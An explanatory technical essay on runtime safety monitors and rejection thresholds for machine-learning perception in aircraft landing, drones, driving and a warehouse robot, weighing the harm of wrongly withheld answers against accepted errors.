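$$\text{Residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^S_{f^*}(x_i) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i)\right)$$

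$$\text{Availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^M_f(x_i) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x_i)\right)$$

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the progress lost. Adding safety gain and residual hazard cancels out the monitored system's safety and leaves the average difference in safety between the perfect model and the unmonitored one. The sum is therefore the same for every monitor tested on the same model and data.

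### When rejecting a correct output reduces safety

Suppose the model is right about $x$ and the monitor rejects its output. Without the monitor, the system would have done as well as with a perfect model, which Guerin and colleagues assume leads to the best possible behaviour. The rejection therefore contributes

$$R^S_{(f,m)}(x) - R^S_{f^*}(x) \le 0$$

to the safety gain. If the fallback is less safe than acting on the correct output, the contribution is negative. The general definitions can thus count a wrongly withheld answer as a loss of safety.

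Using these measures, though, requires choosing the returns. For classifiers, Guerin and colleagues describe a common choice in which the safety return is 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong output and 1 otherwise. Rejecting a correct output then contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the safety gain and appears only as an availability cost. This choice assumes that the fallback is always as safe as a correct answer. If the warehouse robot stopped in front of a forklift, these returns would count only the late delivery and leave out the risk of a collision.

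The assumption is easy to relax. Let accepting a wrong output cost 1, and let the fallback cost $h$ whether or not the withheld output was correct. If the monitor rejects a share $a$ of all inputs where the model was wrong and a share $b$ where it was right, the simple scoring gives a safety gain of $a$ and an availability cost of $b$. The safety gain with the fallback's harm included is

$$a(1-h) - bh = a - h(a+b).$$

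The net benefit of the rejections is positive only if $h < a/(a+b)$, the share of rejected outputs that were wrong. This condition applies Chow's comparison to all the rejections together.

Guerin and colleagues study a drone that has lost its position and is looking for a safe place to land in a city. If its monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it happens to be. Rejecting a good landing zone can therefore be dangerous, and the monitor's safety gain on an image can be negative. They tested the monitor on 420 images, most of them deliberately degraded. The monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard when they scored each candidate separately and ignored wrong rejections, but about a third when they compared the places where the drone would finally land.

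They also simulated a car whose monitor applied the brakes when it detected a poor image or an implausible detection. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.187 and an availability cost of only 0.065 when scored on the detector's errors. In the 53 simulated drives, it prevented half of the accidents but reduced the time the car spent moving by 80 percent. Even scoring the outcomes of the drives could not show any harm from needless braking, such as a rear-end collision, because only hitting the pedestrian lowered the safety return.

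### Detecting a runway

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (April 2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues applied the three measures to aircraft landing. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, to find the runway in images from an approaching aircraft, then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there.

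They compared three monitors. The first rejects images taken outside the intended approach path, using the aircraft's position and angle. The second rejects images with unusual brightness, saturation, texture or number of edges. The third checks whether the detector's internal signals resemble those that accompanied correct detections in training.

The first three columns of figures below are their results. They did not measure the harm of the fallback, so the last two columns apply the formula above with imagined values of $h$:

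| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain if $h = 0.1$ | Safety gain if $h = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approach path | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.026 | −0.016 |
| Unusual images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.022 | −0.016 |
| Internal signals | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.029 | 0.008 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.056 | −0.025 |

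Without a monitor, the detector made an error on about 20 percent of the images. The three monitors together caught about half of these errors. They also rejected 39 percent of the detector's correct outputs, which made up 31 percent of all images. Some of those images were outside the intended approach path, where the system is not meant to operate. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

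About 24 percent of the outputs that the three combined monitors rejected were wrong. If a rejection is more than 0.24 times as harmful as an accepted error, using all three monitors is less safe than using none. The monitor of internal signals has the lowest safety gain in the simple scoring, but 38 percent of the outputs it rejected were wrong, so it can still be useful when the fallback is more harmful.

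A second experiment used images degraded by blur, fog, noise and other effects. With medium blur, the monitor for unusual images had a residual hazard of zero because it rejected every image, including the 58 percent that the detector got right. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare, but bad conditions may last for a whole approach. In the heaviest simulated fog, the monitor rejected about 95 percent of the images, so a real aircraft could go without an answer for many images in a row.

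### Early approach and the last seconds

The approach path in the study runs from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles from the runway. At an assumed speed of 70 m/s, an aircraft is about 80 seconds away at the start and 2 seconds away at the end. Dario and colleagues scored each image on its own and did not break down the results by distance, so we cannot tell from their results whether a rejection does more harm near the ground. The following argument is an inference from how landings work.

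At 3 nautical miles from the runway, a system that abstains for two seconds has most of the approach left to find the runway again. The crew can also use other instruments or break off the landing. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates a limit on how far its position estimate could be off. If the limit is too large, the system marks the estimate as unavailable so that secondary instruments can take over. Two seconds from the runway, the same abstention uses up all the remaining time. Someone may still be able to take over, but only if they are already prepared.

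Suppose $h$ is 0.02 early in the approach and 0.3 in the last seconds. If the monitors' rejection rates were the same at both distances, the safety gain from all three would be about 0.089 early on and −0.025 at the end. The monitors could then improve safety for most of the approach but make the landing more dangerous.

An accepted error probably also becomes more harmful near the ground, because later images can't correct it. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) also note in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* that at low altitude, small errors in locating the runway's corners can have a large effect on the calculated position. As with the ticket classifier, whether the monitor should become more or less strict depends on whether the harm from errors or the harm from rejections rises faster. It is probably better to apply the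 strictest checks while the crew can still easily break off the landing.

This is difficult to test with the available data. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that existing runway datasets, including the one that Dario and colleagues used, consist mainly of individual images. The PASS simulator produces continuous approaches with known positions, which researchers could use to see how rejections cluster as the aircraft descends. But the simulated flights follow prescribed paths, so a rejection would not change what the aircraft does next. Measuring $h$ requires a simulation in which the aircraft or its crew responds to rejections.

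Bruvik and colleagues also limit how often the check for faulty measurements may raise a false alarm. The limit comes from a continuity requirement, which restricts how often a navigation system may drop out during an operation. A designer could set a lower limit for the last seconds of the operation, but a limit on how often dropouts happen does not measure the harm each one does.

### A driving monitor with no safety gain

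*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor based on fuzzy rules, which people can read and which an image can fit partially. The rules relate weather, road type, time of day and image quality to objects that a camera-based detector misses. The paper compares the monitor with four others on about 2,300 driving images, in conditions where the detector was supposed to be reliable.

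At first they counted every missed object as an error. The fuzzy monitor then had a safety gain of 0.0175 and an availability cost of 0.0145. It rejected 3.2 percent of the images, and the detector had missed something in more than half of those. They then counted only hazardous misses, those that could lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
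|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor rejected 3.2 percent of the images, but none contained a hazardous miss. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the reliable conditions, which left little hazard to remove. They conclude that the monitor can improve safety without greatly reducing availability. The low availability cost supports the claim about availability, but a safety gain of zero does not support the claim that the monitor can improve safety. If its fallback did any harm, the monitor would make the system less safe.

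The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses by rejecting 77 percent of the images. Only about one rejection in 160 prevented a hazard, so the rejections would reduce harm overall only if the fallback were less than about 1/160 as harmful as a hazardous miss. Salvi and colleagues expect such rejections to cause frequent requests for the driver to take over. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) warns that handing over to a driver can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. Salvi and colleagues' scoring would record either harm only as lost availability.

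These figures are rough. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the total ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057. A total of 0.005 also corresponds to only about a dozen images, so one or two could change the comparison considerably.

### Evaluating each operating state separately

A test that measures the harm of rejections should keep the operating states apart, using the states from the hazard analysis. For each state, the evaluator should:

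1. Record the answer that the classifier would have given on every input, including those it rejects.
2. Count the correct answers that it withheld.
3. Record what the fallback did each time and what happened next.
4. Put a loss on each outcome, using the same scale as for wrong answers.

If the test has $n_s$ inputs in state $s$, the average harm is

$$H(s) = \frac{1}{n_s}\left(\sum_{\text{wrong answers given}} C_e(s) + \sum_{\text{answers withheld}} L_i\right),$$

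where $L_i$ is the loss after the fallback on input $i$. If a correct answer would have cost nothing, the part of the second sum that comes from correct answers is the harm caused by withholding them.

The third step is the hardest. In a simulator, the evaluator can run the same scenario twice, once with the answer and once without it. When a person is the fallback, the test has to include their reaction, since clinicians in the respiratory failure study missed more treatments after being told the model had abstained.

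The evaluator also needs enough tests in urgent states. If 5 percent of 2,000 test inputs are urgent, only 100 are. Even if none of those leads to an accident, the true accident rate in urgent states could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. Testing extra urgent cases gives a more precise estimate, and the evaluator can weight urgent cases by how often they occur when calculating an overall average.

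Here is an imagined comparison of two systems that use the same classifier but withhold different answers. Of 1,000 inputs, 900 are ordinary and 100 are urgent, and both systems answer 820. In the urgent state, a wrong answer costs 10 and a rejection costs 5:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answered inputs | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Urgent inputs answered | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong answers given, urgent | 0 | 14 |
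| Correct answers withheld, urgent | 60 | 4 |
| Average harm per urgent input | 4.0 | 1.9 |

System A has the higher pooled accuracy and makes no errors in the urgent state. But it withholds 80 urgent answers, 60 of them correct, at a total cost of 400. In the same state, System B's 14 errors and 10 rejections cost 190. Under the simple scoring for classifiers, System A would also have the higher safety gain, the lower residual hazard and, since both systems reject 180 inputs, the lower availability cost.

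The result depends on the fallback. If an urgent rejection cost less than 2, System A would do less harm in the urgent state as well.

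## Errors in confidence and state, and the case for a fixed threshold

To match System B's results, a designer has to lower the threshold in the urgent state. This helps only if the system can detect that state and the classifier's confidence is accurate in it. Neither is guaranteed, so a designer might reasonably prefer a fixed threshold to one that varies based on bad estimates.

### Correcting the confidence or changing the threshold

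Suppose the warehouse robot's classifier is underconfident in the forklift crossing. When it reports a side with a confidence of 0.6, it is right 90 percent of the time. The threshold there is 0.80, so the robot stops and incurs a loss of 200, although moving would have an expected loss of only 100.

The engineers could recalibrate the classifier so that it reports 0.9 in these cases and keep the threshold at 0.80, or they could leave the confidence alone and lower the threshold to 0.6. Either change gets the robot moving, but lowering the threshold goes wrong when the model changes. Suppose a retrained model is well calibrated, so that a confidence of 0.6 now means it is right 60 percent of the time. With the lower threshold the robot still moves, and its expected loss is 400, compared with 200 for stopping. If the engineers had chosen recalibration, they would fit a new correction to the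 new model, and the robot would stop because 0.6 is below 0.80.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) reports that retraining tends to change the scores of security software and break the systems that use them. Berlin converts each new model's scores to a fixed scale, on which a given score always means the same false-alarm rate. In a test on credit card fraud, the raw score for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent was 0.0207, and the one for 0.01 percent was 0.9993. On the fixed scale, these rates correspond to scores of 0.5 and 0.7 for every model. Chow's rule needs a scale based on the chance that an answer is right, but that scale would also keep the threshold's meaning the same after an update.

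Sayin and colleagues measured how much recalibration helps when Chow's threshold is applied to the confidence of several text classifiers. They scored a correct answer as 1, a rejection as 0 and an error as −10. One hate-speech detector scored −1.5 per item, much worse than using no model. After recalibration it scored 0, presumably because it rejected nearly everything. They concluded that tuning the threshold on separate data seemed to work better than recalibrating. Tuning is a reasonable shortcut for one model with one set of costs, but the designer has to repeat it whenever either changes. Their recalibration method adjusts all confidences with a single number, so it can't correct a model that is underconfident in one state and overconfident in another.

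### Separate thresholds for separate classes

Confidence can also be wrong by different amounts for different classes. Suppose a classifier identifies crops in aerial images, and a rejection counts as 0.2 of an error. When it is right 80 percent of the time, its confidence is 0.9 for potatoes, which is too high, and 0.7 for carrots, which is too low. A single threshold of 0.8 accepts some potato answers that are too unreliable and rejects some carrot answers that are reliable enough. Thresholds of 0.9 for potatoes and 0.7 for carrots would correct both mistakes.

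Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, propose class-specific thresholds for this reason. They show that one threshold does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated class probabilities contain significant errors. They tested separate thresholds on pixels from images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with five classes, including sugar beets, potatoes and carrots. Both classifiers were more accurate with separate thresholds than with one, at rejection rates of up to 20 percent. However, they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels used for the comparison. Five adjustable thresholds can fit chance patterns in a dataset better than one, so the gain on new images would probably be smaller. Tortorella (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*,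 also found Chow's rule inappropriate when the probability estimates were unreliable.

The costs were the same throughout, so these results do not show that the threshold should vary with the operating state. The extra thresholds make up for inaccurate confidence. A designer could instead calibrate each class separately and let the threshold depend only on costs.

### When urgent data are scarce

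Urgent states are often rare, so engineers may have few cases with which to check the classifier's confidence there. The number they need depends on the threshold. To estimate an error probability $e$ to within a fraction $r$ of its value, they need roughly

$$n = \frac{4(1-e)}{r^2 e}$$

answers with confidence near the threshold. (Berlin uses a simpler version for small probabilities.) For an estimate within 25 percent, the robot's threshold of 0.999 in the open aisle requires about 64,000 answers, while its threshold of 0.80 in the crossing requires 256. In both places, an error of 25 percent changes the expected loss by a quarter of the cost of a rejection. An urgent state with a low threshold therefore needs far less data, though a new system may not have even 256 cases.

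A common response to scarce data is to abstain until enough evidence shows that the answers are reliable. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested rules that let a language model answer only if its error rate was demonstrably below a limit. With a limit of 5 percent and between 60 and 350 answers to learn from, the observed error rate had to be below about 2 to 3 percent to pass. In most runs, no threshold passed. When conditions differed from those in the original data, the rules that relied on that data alone made one model abstain on every input and let another answer only 1.4 percent of inputs.

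Using the lowest plausible accuracy is a careful policy when abstaining does little harm, but in the crossing it would leave the robot standing in front of forklifts. Suppose the engineers have only 20 answers with confidence near 0.80, and 17 of them were right. The true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 62 percent, and a rule that used this figure would stop the robot. A reasonable best estimate is 82 percent, which gives an expected loss of about 180 for moving and 200 for stopping. When both options can hurt someone, the engineers should use their best estimate instead of assuming the worst about only one of them.

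Data from other states are a poor substitute. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold on hard questions and applied it to easy ones. The model answered none of them, but with a threshold set on easy questions it answered all of them, with an error rate of 0.8 percent. *SIEVES* (2026) had better results when it chose a threshold on one set of image questions and used it unchanged on five others. The threshold worked well in many settings, but the paper concludes that this does not show that the risk is controlled under new conditions.

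### Confidence in fog, at night and in a new hospital

Recent studies disagree about which way confidence goes wrong when conditions change. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Detection performance fell by up to 63 percent at night, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy stayed below 0.03 for the YOLO detectors, a widely used family. For another detector, DETR, the gap rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. The gap covers only objects that the detectors reported, because a pedestrian whom a detector misses has no confidence score to check.

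Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, found that detection confidence was too low in fog. If a missed object is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a system should keep any detection with at least a 1/11 (9.1 percent) chance of being real. In their fog images, 17 percent of the detections with confidence near that cut-off were real, so some just below it must have been worth keeping, and the system would have discarded them.

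*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found overconfidence instead, in tests that included cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images. On clean images, confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. As the images became more degraded, abstaining on the least confident 10 percent helped less and eventually not at all, and for the most overconfident models it lowered accuracy. Recalibration can't repair a bad confidence ranking, so *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends recalibrating after moderate changes and retraining when severe changes have damaged the ranking.

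A fixed threshold does not avoid any of these problems, since it uses the same confidences. If the classifier is underconfident in an urgent state, a fixed high threshold makes it withhold even more good answers. If the classifier is overconfident there, a lower threshold lets through more wrong answers. The designer has to check which error is occurring before lowering the threshold, and keep checking afterwards. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) similarly recommends monitoring the system, retraining it when its reliability breaks down, and then testing the threshold again.

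But monitoring may react slowly. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), 2,000 checks detected a small change in the relation between inputs and correct answers only 11.3 percent of the time. After a larger change, recalibrating with fresh labels restored the accuracy of accepted answers to 91 percent but roughly halved coverage. The lost coverage would also do harm in an urgent state.

### If the system may have misread the state

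So far, the system has always known its operating state. Suppose instead that it estimates a probability $q$ that the state is urgent ($u$) and $1-q$ that it is ordinary ($o$). If the chance of a wrong answer is the same in both states and a correct answer costs nothing, comparing expected losses gives a threshold of

$$1 - \frac{q\,C_r(u) + (1-q)\,C_r(o)}{q\,C_e(u) + (1-q)\,C_e(o)}.$$

With the robot's costs from the hazard analysis, the formula gives:

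| Probability of being in the crossing | Expected rejection cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.10 | 20.9 | 0.979 |
| 0.25 | 50.8 | 0.949 |
| 0.50 | 100.5 | 0.900 |
| 0.90 | 180.1 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.800 |

At a confidence of 0.95, the robot should move once the probability of being in the crossing exceeds about 25 percent, even though it is probably in the open aisle. If it used the threshold for the more likely place, then at a probability of 40 percent it would stop and lose about 81, instead of moving and losing 50.

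The designer has to average the costs before dividing them, because averaging the thresholds can give a different answer. If both costs in the crossing were twice as high, at 400 and 2,000, the threshold there would still be 0.80. When the two states are equally likely, the average of their thresholds is 0.90, but averaging the costs first gives about 0.87 because mistakes in the crossing do more harm. If the classifier is also less accurate in one of the states, the expected loss of answering has to use a separate error probability for each.

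### Fog that affects both estimates

The formula works only if the system estimates $q$ well. Fog can make a camera's classifier unreliable and also hide the evidence that the state has changed. For example, suppose there is fog 5 percent of the time, and the classifier's confidence is badly wrong in 1 percent of cases in clear air and 50 percent in fog. Suppose the system also misreads the state at those same rates. Each error then happens in 3.45 percent of cases overall, so an engineer who assumed the errors were independent would expect both in about 0.12 percent. Even if they are independent within each kind of weather, both happen in about 1.26 percent of cases, about ten times as often, and nearly always in fog.

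Taylor and colleagues ran into this problem with their separate thresholds for each weather condition. The thresholds worked when the dataset supplied the weather, but the estimators they built from camera images alone could not distinguish fog from other conditions. The classifier's confidence may not help either. *Beyond Accuracy* concludes that, in its experiments, confidence could not be used to detect a change in conditions.

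In a similar case on real US roads, NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance software, FSD, fails to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver. The investigation lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA (2026), in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The investigation is not a finding that the cars are defective, and it concerns warnings, not confidence thresholds. But a threshold that depended on the same check would have kept its clear-weather value in those crashes.

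It is safer to get the state from a source that fog does not affect, such as wheel speed or the robot's position on a map. The designer should also account for how often the state monitor is wrong. In the fog example, a reading of "clear" still leaves a 2.6 percent chance of fog, so the system should set $q$ to 0.026 instead of 0. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends assessing influences such as poor visibility, sensor limitations and situations missing from the training data while the system operates.

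### Switching back and forth

Suppose the robot is at the edge of the crossing with a steady confidence of 0.95, and its estimated probability of being in the crossing fluctuates between 0.20 and 0.30. It should move when that probability is above 0.25 and stop when it is below, so it could start and stop several times a second. In any single decision, the wrong choice adds only about 10 to the expected loss. But a robot that keeps starting and stopping could confuse a forklift driver or end up stuck halfway into the crossing. Chow's rule does not account for this risk because it treats each decision separately.

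Hysteresis can reduce the switching by using one limit for entering a state and another for leaving it, as a thermostat does. The robot could switch to the crossing's threshold when the probability rises above 0.35, and back to the aisle's only when it falls below 0.15. At a confidence of 0.95, waiting for these limits adds at most about 21 to the expected loss of a decision.

Hysteresis also delays the response to a real change, which may be unacceptable when a car has just lost the distance it needs to brake. If entering the urgent state late is worse than leaving it late, the designer can lower the limit for entering it.

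### Trading injuries against convenience

Even with perfect estimates, minimizing expected cost may lead to an unacceptable result. In the warehouse, an injury costs 10,000 units and a short delay costs 1. If a manager decides that deliveries are more valuable and raises the cost of a delay to 10, the threshold in the open aisle falls from 0.999 to 0.99. In 10,000 encounters at a confidence of 0.99, the robot would now injure about ten people to avoid 10,000 short delays, although the danger has not changed.

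A fixed limit on risk prevents this. Suppose the warehouse allows at most one injury per 1,000 encounters in each state. One wrong answer in ten causes an injury, so moving meets the limit only when confidence is at least 0.99, whatever the cost of a delay. In the crossing, stopping has a 2 percent chance of an injury, so neither moving nor stopping meets the limit when confidence is below 0.99.

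The limit has to apply to the harm we want to control. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to limit errors without assigning costs, and accepts an answer only if the prediction set contains exactly one label. The chosen error rate applies to all the sets, and when there are two classes, this includes sets with both labels, which are never wrong. Suppose the rate is 5 percent, half the sets contain one label and the other half contain both. All the errors then fall in the single-label half, so 10 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. The paper derives the correct error rate for accepted answers, which some earlier work had got wrong. But this rate does not limit the harm from rejections. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* caps the rejection rate for each class, which limits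 the number of rejections but not how harmful they are.

Limiting missed detections can also cause many false alarms. Taylor and colleagues required their detector to miss no more than 20 percent of objects in each weather condition. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25 percent in fog. Separate thresholds for each condition met the limit but produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image, depending on the condition. No threshold could meet some stricter limits, because the detector never found 11 to 18 percent of the objects.

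A designer can combine limits with costs by first ruling out options with an intolerable risk and then choosing the one with the lowest expected cost among the rest. If no option is tolerable, the system should take the least harmful one until the designer improves the fallback. Taylor and colleagues plan a similar design, in which a limit on misses can override the user's chosen trade-off, but they have not yet tested it.

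A fixed limit on crash risk can require different thresholds in different driving situations, because a wrong answer is more likely to cause a crash in some situations than in others. Czarnecki and Salay propose using a hazard analysis to set limits on uncertainty for different situations so that the risk of a crash stays reasonable.

### Reasons to keep one threshold

One threshold is easier to validate than several, because the confidence has to be accurate only near that value. A system with several thresholds needs accurate confidence near each of them, as Berlin notes of security software that blocks, alerts or escalates at different scores. Engineers also have to test how such a system moves between states. A fixed threshold still needs testing in every urgent state, however, so it saves less work than it seems to.

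Coverage is also more predictable with a fixed threshold. If a crisis raised the share of urgent inputs in the earlier example from 5 to 50 percent, coverage would stay at 23 percent with one threshold but rise from 23 to 50 percent with two. A manager who has to staff a review desk may prefer constant coverage, although the extra answers would be useful in a crisis. Harder inputs would change coverage under either design.

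After an accident, an investigator can check a fixed threshold using only the recorded confidence. Checking a varying threshold also requires the estimated state, the costs and the reasons for them. Good records help, but a simple component is still easier to assure. Schneider and colleagues argue for assessing risk while a system operates, but they also suggest that simple, conventionally built supervisors could serve as a last layer of defence.

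Taylor and colleagues kept a single threshold as an option because it is "one auditable number". Using a separate threshold for each weather condition gave no gain, with costs 0.98 to 1.03 times those of a single threshold. But the comparison assigned the same cost to a missed object in all weather. It shows that a change in the images may not require a new threshold, but it does not test what happens when the costs change.

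One threshold is also nearly as good when the cost ratio barely varies. Suppose the ratio is 0.08 in half the cases and 0.12 in the other half, and error probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. By the excess-loss formula, using 0.10 for both adds 0.0004 to an average loss of about 0.09, less than half a percent. If the designer instead estimates the two ratios separately and each estimate is off by 0.05, the excess is 0.0025, about six times as much. A single estimate based on all the data is likely to be more accurate. Separate thresholds are therefore worthwhile only if the cost ratios differ by more than the likely error in estimating them.

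### A short table of thresholds or a better fallback

A designer can choose a middle option between a single constant threshold and one that changes continuously: a short table that assigns thresholds to a few states the system recognises reliably. States with similar cost ratios can share an entry, and the robot needs only two entries. Engineers can test each threshold separately, and a reviewer can read the whole table.

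The designer can also improve the fallback. Suppose that 2 percent of the robot's encounters are in the crossing and that its confidence is always 0.95. These are the expected losses under four designs:

| Design | Open aisle | Crossing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One threshold of 0.995 | 1 | 200 | 5.0 |
| Thresholds of 0.999 and 0.80 | 1 | 50 | 2.0 |
| One threshold of 0.995, and the robot reverses out of the crossing | 1 | 10 | 1.2 |

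Adding a second threshold reduces the average loss from 5.0 to 2.0. Teaching the robot to reverse, without adding a second threshold, reduces it to 1.7 even with the more cautious cost of 38 for reversing. The robot still has to recognise that it is in the crossing before it can use this better fallback.

Once the robot can reverse, the right thresholds for the two places are 0.999 and 0.99, and a single threshold is nearly good enough for both. A car that no longer has room to stop may have no comparable fallback, so the choice of threshold matters much more for the car.
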